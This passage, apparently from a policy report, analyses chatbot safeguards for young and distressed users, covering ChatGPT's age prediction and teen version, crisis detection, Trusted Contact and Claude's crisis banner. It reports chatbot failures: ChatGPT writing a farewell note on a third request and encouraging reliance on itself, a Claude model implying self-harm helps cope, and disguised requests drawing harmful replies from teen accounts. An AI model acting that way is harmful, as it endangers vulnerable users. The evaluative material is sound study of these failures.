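A patient in distress may also face decisions about treatment, money or where to live. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs when someone else may decide for a person aged 16 or over. Under the Act, others must assume that a person can decide unless someone shows otherwise. Before treating a person as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help them do so, and they may not infer incapacity merely because a decision is unwise.

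People lack capacity for a decision if, at the time, an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up, or communicate a choice. Lacking one of these abilities is enough. The disturbance can be temporary, so severe drunkenness may qualify. Nobody may conclude that a person lacks capacity merely because of their age, appearance or diagnosis.

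A 1993 court case shows how specific this judgement can be. A man with paranoid schizophrenia in a secure psychiatric hospital refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg below the knee. Although he had delusions of a great international career in medicine, the High Court found that he understood the advice about his leg and could weigh it, so the surgeons could not operate without his consent. The 2005 Act uses a similar test.

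After a bottle of wine, the widow may be unable to weigh an offer on her house but still able to decide to phone her sister. By the next morning she can probably decide about the house too. If she then sells it for less than her neighbours think wise, that does not prove she lacked capacity.

The presumption of capacity still leaves clinicians ways to protect someone whose life is in danger. The separate Mental Health Act 1983 lets them detain some people with a mental disorder for their own safety, even if those people have capacity. NHS England also tells staff to share information without consent when there is an immediate risk to life. But it warns that fear of being sent to hospital often stops people from disclosing suicidal thoughts, so a drastic response can discourage the disclosures that clinicians rely on to know when to act. NICE asks staff to use the least restrictive measures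 that will keep a patient safe.

The principles of the Mental Capacity Act would rule out several paternalistic designs if they were applied to chatbots. A company could not put every user with depression into a restricted mode, or treat a plan to leave a steady job as evidence of illness. If a user seemed unable to make one decision, the chatbot would still have to respect her other choices and check later whether she could now make that one. It could still refuse by default to help anyone harm themselves.

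Clinicians often assess capacity by explaining a decision and asking the person to explain it back. A chatbot could use the same method, although typed answers are weaker evidence than an interview. Before it helps the widow accept the offer, it could state the price and the moving date, then ask where she plans to live afterwards. If she doesn't know, that is a better reason to suggest waiting until morning than her husband's death.

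## ChatGPT's age prediction and its version for teenagers

OpenAI has more than a billion users a week, and it bases ChatGPT's strictest protections on age group rather than each person's needs. Users under 18 get a different version, ChatGPT for Teens. Because some of them lie about their age, OpenAI uses software to guess which users are under 18.

The deaths of several teenagers put chatbot companies under pressure. In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American, died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a character on Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters. His mother sued the company, accusing it of drawing him into a fictional world that he no longer wanted to leave (Koh, 2026, *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*). Character.AI and Google, another defendant, later agreed to settle. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide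 in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT influenced his death (The AI Track, *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users*). The lawsuits don't prove what caused the deaths, but by their families' accounts, both boys had long private conversations with chatbots that their parents knew little about.

In September 2025 OpenAI announced parental controls and a version of ChatGPT with age-appropriate rules, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users* reported.

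### How OpenAI sorts accounts

OpenAI puts users who give an age between 13 and 17 directly into the teen version. For everyone else, it relies on age prediction, which it began to roll out on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. Neither source gives the weight of each signal.

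In late November 2026 the process worked like this:

1. The software estimates whether the user is under 18. It can overrule the date of birth the user gave.
2. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT switches on the teen protections. The account stays open, and a user who previously had the adult version gets an email and a prompt to verify her age.
3. An adult who objects goes to Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both.
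4. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, ChatGPT removes the protections and OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account.

A user's category can change until she verifies her age. A new prediction can move an account into the teen version after months in the adult one, so an adult can be wrongly flagged more than once. If the chance of a wrong flag were 1% each month, independent of earlier months, about 11% of adults would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year. Wrong flags are probably spread less evenly than this, because software tends to repeat its mistakes about the same people.

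OpenAI promises that adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them to the version for teenagers, but other users may not have the option. In November, a fault in the phone apps also showed the option to people who weren't eligible.

### What the teen version changes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which runs in the same app with different settings, on 18 August 2026. Since January, ChatGPT had already been limiting graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and material on risky viral challenges or extreme dieting for accounts flagged as under 18. It was also supposed to avoid sexual, romantic and violent role play with these users.

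OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes added tools for homework and healthier use. Study Mode uses questions to guide a student through a problem, and reminders encourage teenagers to take breaks. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations.

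### How often the prediction is wrong

OpenAI admits that age prediction is "not perfect", but its published descriptions contain no error rates. The best-known figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same figure, which implies a sensitivity of about 88% at the time. Neither account covers the opposite error, classing adults as minors.

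The Decoder puts the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million, roughly a tenth of the total. Suppose that 10% of accounts belong to minors, and that the software flags 90% of minors' accounts and wrongly flags 5% of adults'. Out of 10,000 accounts, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 that belong to minors and 450 of the 9,000 that belong to adults. A third of the 1,350 flagged accounts would therefore belong to adults, while 100 minors would keep the adult version.

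The share of wrong flags could easily be higher, because some teenagers state their true age and OpenAI doesn't need to guess it. If half of the minors do this, 500 remain among 9,500 accounts. The software would flag 450 of those minors and still flag 450 adults, so half of its flags would be wrong.

Mistakes are probably most common among users close to 18. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same class ask about the same homework at the same hours, so software that judges by habits can hardly tell them apart. Mistaking a 19-year-old for a 17-year-old is also less serious than mistaking a 13-year-old for an adult. But the software also misclassifies older adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from paying subscribers and suggests that late-night use may be one cause. If so, the widow could be placed in the teen version because her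 husband's death led her to start writing after midnight in March.

### Tests with accounts posing as teenagers

Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, ran more than 4,000 prompts through ChatGPT, about half before the August launch and half after it. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk", the worst rating on its scale, and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), so it had no obvious reason to treat ChatGPT harshly.

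Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play and generally gave no instructions for self-harm or disordered eating. Clinicians judged much of what it wrote about mental health to be sound.

ChatGPT's age prediction performed badly in testing. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then behaved like young teenagers, writing about puberty, middle-school homework and summer camp. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but none of the accounts moved into the teen version.

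*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age. During that time, the company says, users get some extra protection, though less than in the teen version. A seven-day test therefore can't show that the accounts would never have been moved to the teen version. It is also reasonable not to rely on a single statement, since an adult might write "I'm 13" in a story. But two weeks is a long time for a child who keeps mentioning middle school, and ChatGPT could ask whether the user is under 18.

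The testers also linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts. They discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly, for up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that they did much of this testing before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. The Youth AI Safety Institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay explains only part of the result. The delay also means that a parent who links the accounts one evening because her son seems desperate may get no alert that night.

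Accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did produce four alerts. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after it within an hour. The testers concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. They may be right, but four alerts are weak evidence for how the system works.

Common Sense also measured how ChatGPT responds to a teenager in crisis. Three psychiatrists chose 201 prompts in advance that called for a crisis resource. Testers sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, with these results:

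| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The group's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals, comes from the third row. It is less serious than it sounds, because 94% of replies recommended a trusted adult, so at least three-quarters of the "missed" cases must have included that advice. The three-point drop is also small enough to be due to chance. The drop in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss. On prompts about depression, these referrals fell from 63% to 3%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings aren't necessarily responsible.

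ChatGPT also gave false positives, offering a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for one. A teenager who receives crisis referrals whenever she mentions trouble concentrating may stop reading them.

According to Fried, OpenAI responded that its larger-scale data show more hotline resources appearing for under-18 users over the period. But that number would also rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or more of them were in distress, and it doesn't measure what share of those who needed a hotline saw one.

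A smaller test in November 2026 had worse results. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs from four accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that 41% of the replies were harmful, and that the figure rose to 82% after researchers disguised the requests that ChatGPT had first handled safely. About seven in ten of the disguised requests therefore drew harmful replies. The group counted a reply as harmful if it contained enabling information, even if it also carried a warning. Parents received three alerts, all about suicide or self-harm.

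This is a poor result for a product marketed for its protections, but the test included no adult accounts, so it can't show whether the teen version is safer than the ordinary one. Neither group measured what happens to real teenagers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), Oregon sued OpenAI in November for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents, so a court may examine some of the same claims.

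### Why Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI adopted a stricter rule in late 2025, when it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. They could still use other features, such as making stories. Koh attributes the decision to worries among parents and safety experts about unhealthy interactions.

This rule doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous message. It also removes the risk Xu and colleagues describe, that a child slowly learns from pleasant chats what to expect from a relationship. But a lonely 17-year-old loses the conversations that did him good as well as those that didn't. A wrongly flagged adult loses the main reason to use the service, whereas an adult wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen version can still plan meals and check spreadsheets.

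Character.AI's main product is conversation with a character, so the risk to minors is hard to separate from the product. But many teenagers use ChatGPT for homework, and a ban on minors would end that use too. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, excludes minors altogether. It requires users to have an account and disables accounts it believes belong to people under 18, according to Koh.

### The case for age gates

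An age gate allows or blocks access to all or part of a service according to the user's age. OpenAI makes a developmental argument for its age-based restrictions, pointing to differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and regulate emotions. These are differences between averages, and some 16-year-olds have better judgement than some adults. But a company that can't assess each user has some reason to go by the average, especially for slow harms of the kind Xu and colleagues describe.

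An age cutoff is also easy to test. A regulator can open an account posing as a 13-year-old and see how the service responds, much as researchers in Minnesota sent young-looking buyers into shops. It is harder to prove that a company should have noticed a particular user's grief.

Age gates also support parents' authority, because a teen account gives parents some control over when and how their child uses the chatbot. In ChatGPT that control is limited, because the teenager has to agree to link the accounts and can unlink them at any time.

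Companies also have a reason to separate teenagers from adults because doing so lets them relax the rules for adults. OpenAI had planned to allow erotica for verified adults, and *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that such plans make workable age checks urgent. OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely in March 2026, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems.

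### The case against them

Age checks reduce users' privacy even when they work. OpenAI never receives the selfie or ID, and Persona deletes it within seven days, which limits the damage a thief could do but doesn't rule out theft. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from an outside company that handled age appeals. Prediction spares most people from showing a document, but it requires OpenAI to analyse their habits. Users with eligible accounts can stop this analysis by verifying their age, but they then have to submit a selfie or ID.

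TechRadar quotes an adult user who threatened to cancel a subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Mistakes about age matter more when users lose access altogether. Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts in Australia to enforce a minimum age of 16, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. If 5% of those decisions were wrong, more than 37,500 accounts were blocked by mistake.

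Teenagers can also get around the age gate by giving a false age, using a chatbot that doesn't require an account, or moving to a service with fewer rules. Koh concludes from this that governments should make age checks mandatory and consistent across chatbots. Common Sense goes further and wants companies to treat all users as minors until they prove they are adults. That would catch nearly all minors who log in, but at ChatGPT's size about 900 million adults would have to verify their age or accept the teen version.

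Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age checks for all users and proposes a "child flag" instead. Parents would set it once on a child's phone or computer, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Adults wouldn't have to prove their age, and wrong flags would be rare because parents know how old their children are. The weakness is sensitivity, since the flag protects only children whose parents switch it on. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense warns that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Much of the disagreement depends on how many parents would set the flag. A prompt during phone setup would surely reach more families than a setting parents have to find, but nobody can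 say how many until a government or phone maker tries it.

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is rolling out age-appropriate features for teens* asks whether teenagers will feel safe talking to a chatbot that might alert an adult. Clinicians face the same problem with suicidal patients who fear being sent to hospital. Alerting parents could also endanger a teenager whose father is violent.

Any age gate changes how users are treated abruptly at the cutoff age. Common Sense detected no difference between how ChatGPT treated a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, but once a verified date of birth shows that a user has turned 18, the account leaves the teen version. A girl recovering from an eating disorder can lose the extra limits on dieting content on her birthday, although her illness hasn't changed. The abrupt change at the American drinking age was large enough to have a measurable effect on the death rate.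 A company could make the change at 18 smaller by relaxing some restrictions at 16 and letting users keep others after 18.

### Teen protections that would help adults

Suppose age prediction moves the widow into ChatGPT for Teens. She now gets break reminders at night and a chatbot that should avoid encouraging her to depend on it. If she then takes a selfie to prove she is 41, she loses both. Some of the teen protections would be useful to her, and a user doesn't have to be young to benefit from them.

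Break reminders have almost no downside, though Common Sense's testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts. There is also little downside to pointing distressed users towards friends, family and professionals, or to a rule that ChatGPT shouldn't imply that it has feelings. Quiet Hours could work like the gambling blocks at British banks. The widow could decide at noon to close ChatGPT from one to six in the morning, as long as the locked screen still showed a crisis line. Freedom from advertising might also help her, because a newly bereaved woman with an insurance payout is attractive to advertisers. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* states that adults on the free and cheapest paid plans may see ads, while teenagers currently see none.

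Other teen protections would take away things adults have good reason to want. A novelist may need a violent scene, and a nurse may need a graphic description of a wound. Some adults enjoy romantic role play without harm. Alerts to a parent make no sense for a 41-year-old, although she might choose a friend to receive them.

Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher in Singapore whom Koh quotes, proposes making youth safety filters the default for all users. This is a good idea for break reminders and referrals, because someone who doesn't need them loses only a few seconds. Whether it is a good idea for content filters depends largely on how adults turn them off. If one tap is enough, a 13-year-old can do it too, but requiring a selfie or an ID would mean an age check for everyone who wants the adult version.

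## How ChatGPT and Claude respond to adults in distress

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025, so an age check would not have protected her. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had left a job as a health policy analyst the year before and spent the summer travelling. That autumn she began to sleep badly and feel anxious, and she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, who helped her find doctors and a therapist. None of them knew she was suicidal, but she had been writing to ChatGPT about it for months. She had used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry.

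Her conversations with ChatGPT run to nearly 1,800 pages. She mostly used it for recipes, cover letters and puppy names. When she mentioned suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step list that included professional help, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line. It is unclear whether she contacted the line. ChatGPT twice refused to write a farewell note to her parents, then wrote one when she asked a third time.

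The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT had responded to what Rottenberg asked for rather than to the state she was in. Whiteside would have started with the suicidal thoughts, asking what they had been like that day and what had happened just before they came.

Many adults write to chatbots about suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of active users each week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a billion weekly users, that would be about 1.5 million people. Some are teenagers, but even if a tenth of users were under 18 and were three times as likely as adults to have such conversations, three-quarters of the people having them would be adults.

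### Training ChatGPT with clinicians

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to handle distress better, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating the replies of different models and advising on the approach. OpenAI also drew up detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how ChatGPT should respond. The guides cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI.

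The trigger is what the user writes, whatever her age. OpenAI reported these results for suicide and self-harm:

- In ordinary use, the rate of replies that fell short of OpenAI's guides dropped by an estimated 65%.
- In difficult test conversations, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers than from GPT-4o, an older model.
- On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 91% of replies met the guides, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5.

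The improvement is probably real, since it appeared in both clinicians' and software ratings. How much it matters is harder to tell because OpenAI did not publish the rate of poor replies in ordinary use. A 65% drop could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The clinicians also agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time, so some of the remaining "failures" are matters of opinion.

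All three results measure what ChatGPT writes, not what users do next. The list Rottenberg received contained much of what a guideline would recommend. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR that Rottenberg found the advice easy to ignore, probably because it came as a lot of bullet points.

### Notes that carry a warning into the next conversation

A model that reads only the current conversation can miss a warning from an earlier one. Suppose a widow writes on Tuesday that she sees no reason to go on. On Thursday she opens a new conversation and asks how to find a good home for her dog. Plenty of people ask that because they are moving house, but after Tuesday's message it could be a sign that she is preparing to die.

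OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, the company's answer to this problem. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about parts of a user's history that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT may use a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI says the notes are not meant for personalisation or long-term memory. With such a note, ChatGPT could help the widow with the dog and also ask how she has been since Tuesday.

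OpenAI keeps the notes for a "limited time" but does not say how long that is. Mental health experts advised it on when to create a note, how far back to look and how long to consider it. Deciding how long to keep a note is difficult because suicidal thoughts can change within hours, while a past attempt raises the risk for years. A note that expired after a day would often be useless, but one that lasted for years would become outdated, like a bank's old "recently bereaved" flag. An expiry date at least settles in advance when the safeguard should end.

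OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, were 39% and 52% respectively. Without the starting rates, it is hard to tell how many failures remain. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% safe responses to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

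The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score is more worrying, because if a note wrongly records that a user talked about killing herself when she was discussing a novel, ChatGPT may treat her next few harmless questions as suspicious. OpenAI's announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct the notes. But in ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes, so the notes don't seem to make ChatGPT noticeably more cautious in general.

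### Naming a contact in advance

In May 2026 OpenAI also began to offer adults a way to involve another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, in her settings. The feature becomes active only if that person accepts the invitation within a week.
2. Software monitors her conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
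3. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells her that OpenAI may notify her contact. It encourages her to get in touch with the contact herself and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a possible serious concern, the contact receives a short notice saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and suggesting a check-in. It contains no transcript or details of the chat.

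Either the user or her helper can end the arrangement at any time. As with a clinical safety plan, the user chooses her helper while she is calm enough to choose well. She might pick her sister rather than a brother who would panic. The warning in the third step also gives her a chance to contact her helper herself, which may help her more than the notice would.

Even an hour, which is fast for a human review, is slow in a suicidal crisis. A severe period may last only about an hour and a half, so a notice that arrives after 55 minutes could come near its end. If it arrives at two in the morning, the sister may not read it until breakfast. The notice could still help, because these periods tend to return.

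Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, called the feature "a small step in the right direction" in an interview with NPR. Users can avoid it by opening another account, and a friend who does not accept the invitation may add to the user's stress. Wilcox also objected that it leaves responsibility with the user.

The size of that problem depends on how many people sign up. OpenAI told NPR it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. If 5% of adults named a contact, and the software and reviewers together caught 81% of the crises among them, about 4% of all crises would lead to a notice. Most of the Philippine bank's customers turned down a locked savings account, and someone ashamed of her condition has more reason to decline than a saver does. Rottenberg hid her condition from her parents, her best friend and her therapist, so it is hard to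 guess whom she would have named.

Wilcox would prefer companies to work with crisis services such as 988, so that a trained person could join the conversation and offer help. That would reach people who never name a contact, but it would need many trained people.

### Claude's crisis banner

Anthropic uses a milder measure for Claude's users. A classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories, scans active conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic says that when the classifier detects that support might help, a banner appears with ways to chat with a trained person, call a helpline or find local services. The helpline details come from ThroughLine, a company whose network covers more than 170 countries.

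The classifier's trigger is deliberately broad. According to Anthropic's published protocol, the detection systems also look for fiction with strong themes of suicide or self-harm and for users who ask how to help someone else. A company has to decide what a flag is for before it can count false positives. This banner is for anyone who could use a helpline, so it is correct to flag a mother who is worried about her son, though she would be a false positive if the aim were to find suicidal users.

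Anthropic also trains Claude to respond to distress with care and to point people towards human help. On Claude.ai it adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, shows how much those instructions matter. Anthropic tested the model with the Claude.ai prompt and also with no system prompt through the API, the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude.

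| Suicide and self-harm test, Claude Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to a single risky message | 99.3% | 100% |
| Refusals of a single harmless message | 0% | 0.45% |
| Long conversations handled appropriately throughout | 60% | 94% |

This test is nearly solved for single messages but not for long conversations. The margins of error in the last row are wide, at 14 points for the API and 7 for Claude.ai, but too small to explain the gap between 60% and 94%. The 60% is for the model without the instructions and other safeguards that a finished product may add. Anthropic urges companies that build on the API to add their own safeguards where users may be in distress. Claude Opus 5, a slightly older model, scored 69% and 90%, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model's mental health results as comparable to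 Opus 5's. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

Fable 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, as Whiteside wanted. But Anthropic's experts also found faults that a percentage would not show. The model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, or agreed too readily with a user's fears about seeking help. Anthropic changed the Claude.ai instructions before launch, which it says partly fixed the problem.

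Rottenberg's third request for a note suggests also testing whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong. In late 2025 Anthropic took real conversations about mental health struggles that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and had newer models continue them from the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 4.1. The models have changed since, but the method is good because it tests them in conversations that are already risky.

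### When one correct flag in eight is enough

Neither company's account of these systems gives the sensitivity and specificity of the crisis-detection software. The rates used here, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, are assumptions. Only the prevalence of 0.15% comes from OpenAI.

Out of a million users, 1,500 are in crisis, and the software correctly flags 1,350 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 12%.

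OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations. Its real software may well be more specific than this example. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of users, the measured rate would be about 1%, so OpenAI must have arrived at 0.15% with a stricter method or a corrected count. With a specificity of 99.9%, about 57% of flags would be correct.

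Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. A safeguard is worth switching on when

PPV × benefit of a correct flag > (1 − PPV) × harm of a wrong flag

When 12% of flags are correct, there are about 7.4 wrong flags for every correct one, so flagging is worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct flag is more than 7.4 times the harm of a wrong one. A helpline banner easily meets that condition if even a few people in crisis use it. The 9,985 people who didn't need it lose a second or two, and a banner can't reveal anything to their families.

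If OpenAI alerted a relative for every flag, about 88% of the alerts would go to families of people who were not in crisis. A husband might be told that his wife had been "talking about self-harm" when she was writing a crime story, and would want to know why she denied it. If he were controlling or violent, the alert could put her in danger. After a few false alarms, relatives would also take real alerts less seriously.

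Human review changes the numbers considerably. The table shows how the result depends on how many false flags reviewers reject, assuming they pass on 90% of the real cases they see. The figures are again per million users and based on invented rates.

| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Reviewers reject 80% of false flags | 1,215 | 1,997 | 38% |
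| Reviewers reject 95% | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |
| Reviewers reject 99% | 1,215 | 100 | 92% |

Reviewers also miss 135 people in crisis, on top of the 150 whom the software missed. The false flags they see are all conversations that the software has already misjudged, so rejecting 95% of them may be harder than it sounds. OpenAI concedes that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing", which is one good reason to keep it short and vague.

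Making the feature optional probably helps too, because many people who name a contact are likely to have been in crisis before. If the prevalence among them were 1.5% instead of 0.15%, about 58% of the software's flags would be correct before human review.

Reviewers' workload also limits the alerts. If 10 million people had a Trusted Contact and the software flagged them at the rate in the first example, there would be about 113,000 reviews a week. At five minutes each, these would occupy 236 people full time, which is not a small team. OpenAI must therefore have fewer people enrolled or use a much stricter trigger, which would miss more people.

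The same calculation applies to Wilcox's proposal on a larger scale. With a billion users, there would be 11.3 million flags a week. If a trained person spent 15 minutes on each, the service would need about 71,000 full-time staff. The proposal becomes much more realistic if ChatGPT first asks the user whether she is thinking about suicide and whether she would like to talk to someone. Asking does little harm when the flag is wrong, and her answer is better evidence than the flag.

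### Conversations cut short

Even a mild response can hurt if it ends the conversation. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) describes a user of the Chinese social network RedNote who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot. When the conversation turned to trauma and self-harm, an automated safety warning interrupted it, leaving the user distressed and isolated.

Ni and Yang call this abrupt refusal "secondary harm." In their account, a person who confides in a chatbot comes to feel safe with it, and the refusal arrives when she has revealed the most. She may feel rejected or ashamed and decide not to ask for help again, from a chatbot or a person. They compare the refusal to a therapist dropping a patient without warning, which professional ethics forbids.

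Their evidence is thin, as they admit. It consists of user reports and research on therapy between humans, and nobody has yet measured how often such refusals make people worse. People who had a bad experience are also more likely to post about it than those who called the helpline without difficulty. Still, the mechanism is plausible, since fear of being hospitalized similarly keeps some patients from telling clinicians about suicidal thoughts.

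Ni and Yang propose that chatbots explain their limits before a crisis arises. When a safety rule applies, the chatbot should acknowledge the person's feelings, explain the rule in plain words, and offer a choice of next steps, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. This seems kinder than a scripted reply, but nobody has tested whether it works better. One stage of the proposal encourages the user to come back to the chatbot and continue, which could increase the dependence that OpenAI is trying to reduce.

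OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not want their chatbots to cut off users in distress. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe part of a request and respond carefully to the rest. In one of the sample replies OpenAI published in 2025, ChatGPT suggests calming exercises and human help to a frightened user, then asks what scares them most and keeps talking. Under Anthropic's protocol, Claude should remain supportive when someone expresses distress, on the grounds that feeling heard and less isolated helps people through a crisis.

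Monitoring may also make people say less. A user might avoid certain words if she knows they can lead strangers to read her conversation and alert her sister. Suppose a third of people in crisis stopped writing about it. Even if the software flagged 90% of the rest, it would catch only 60% of all crises, and the people who stopped writing about theirs would lose the helpline banner as well as the alert. OpenAI reduces this risk by making Trusted Contact voluntary and keeping chat details out of the notice. I would be surprised if nobody held back, but there are no published measurements.

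Reiley has the opposite worry, that her daughter told ChatGPT too much. She believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to her friend, her therapist or her parents, and might still be alive. If she is right, a chatbot that people trust less could sometimes save a life. But some people who stop confiding in a chatbot will confide in nobody, and a single case can't show which happens more often. In its reply to NPR, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said its safeguards are designed to identify distress and guide users to real-world help.

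### Grief that never becomes a crisis

Many adults in distress never write anything that would set off these safeguards. 404 Media's *'Tell Everyone'* describes Austin Gordon, who confided in ChatGPT for months before he died by suicide. In 2025, shortly after a break-up, he told it he was still in love with his former partner. ChatGPT replied, "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do. I promise." His message expressed heartbreak but no threat to harm himself, and the reply encouraged him to rely on the chatbot.

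OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to respond better to users who show signs of emotional reliance on it. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and that the October 2025 update cut the rate of poor replies in such conversations by about 80%. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that the business model of general chatbots is to keep people engaged as long as possible. The training and the reminders to take a break work against that incentive, but a company that earns more from frequent users has to keep choosing to use them.

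The widow in March might not trigger even this, because she asks about selling her house but hasn't mentioned suicide, has no delusions, and may not be especially attached to the chatbot. Safety summaries don't cover her situation either. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most tests of chatbots have focused on emergencies, leaving a gap in what is known about other situations. Transluce, which tests AI models independently, found newer models much better in obvious crises than in less clear-cut cases.

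Exhaustion and grief are harder to recognise than an explicit statement about suicide, but they are far more common, so even a poor detector can be useful. If 20% of the people writing after midnight are seriously short of sleep, and software catches only half of them while wrongly flagging a fifth of the others, then out of 1,000 users it would flag 100 tired people and 160 rested ones. About 38% of its flags would be correct, roughly three times the share in the suicide example. That is still far too low to justify blocking anything, but it is high enough to justify having ChatGPT repeat the sale price and the deadline in plain figures before the widow replies to the buyer.

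## Lists of vulnerable people in European law and chatbot rules in US states

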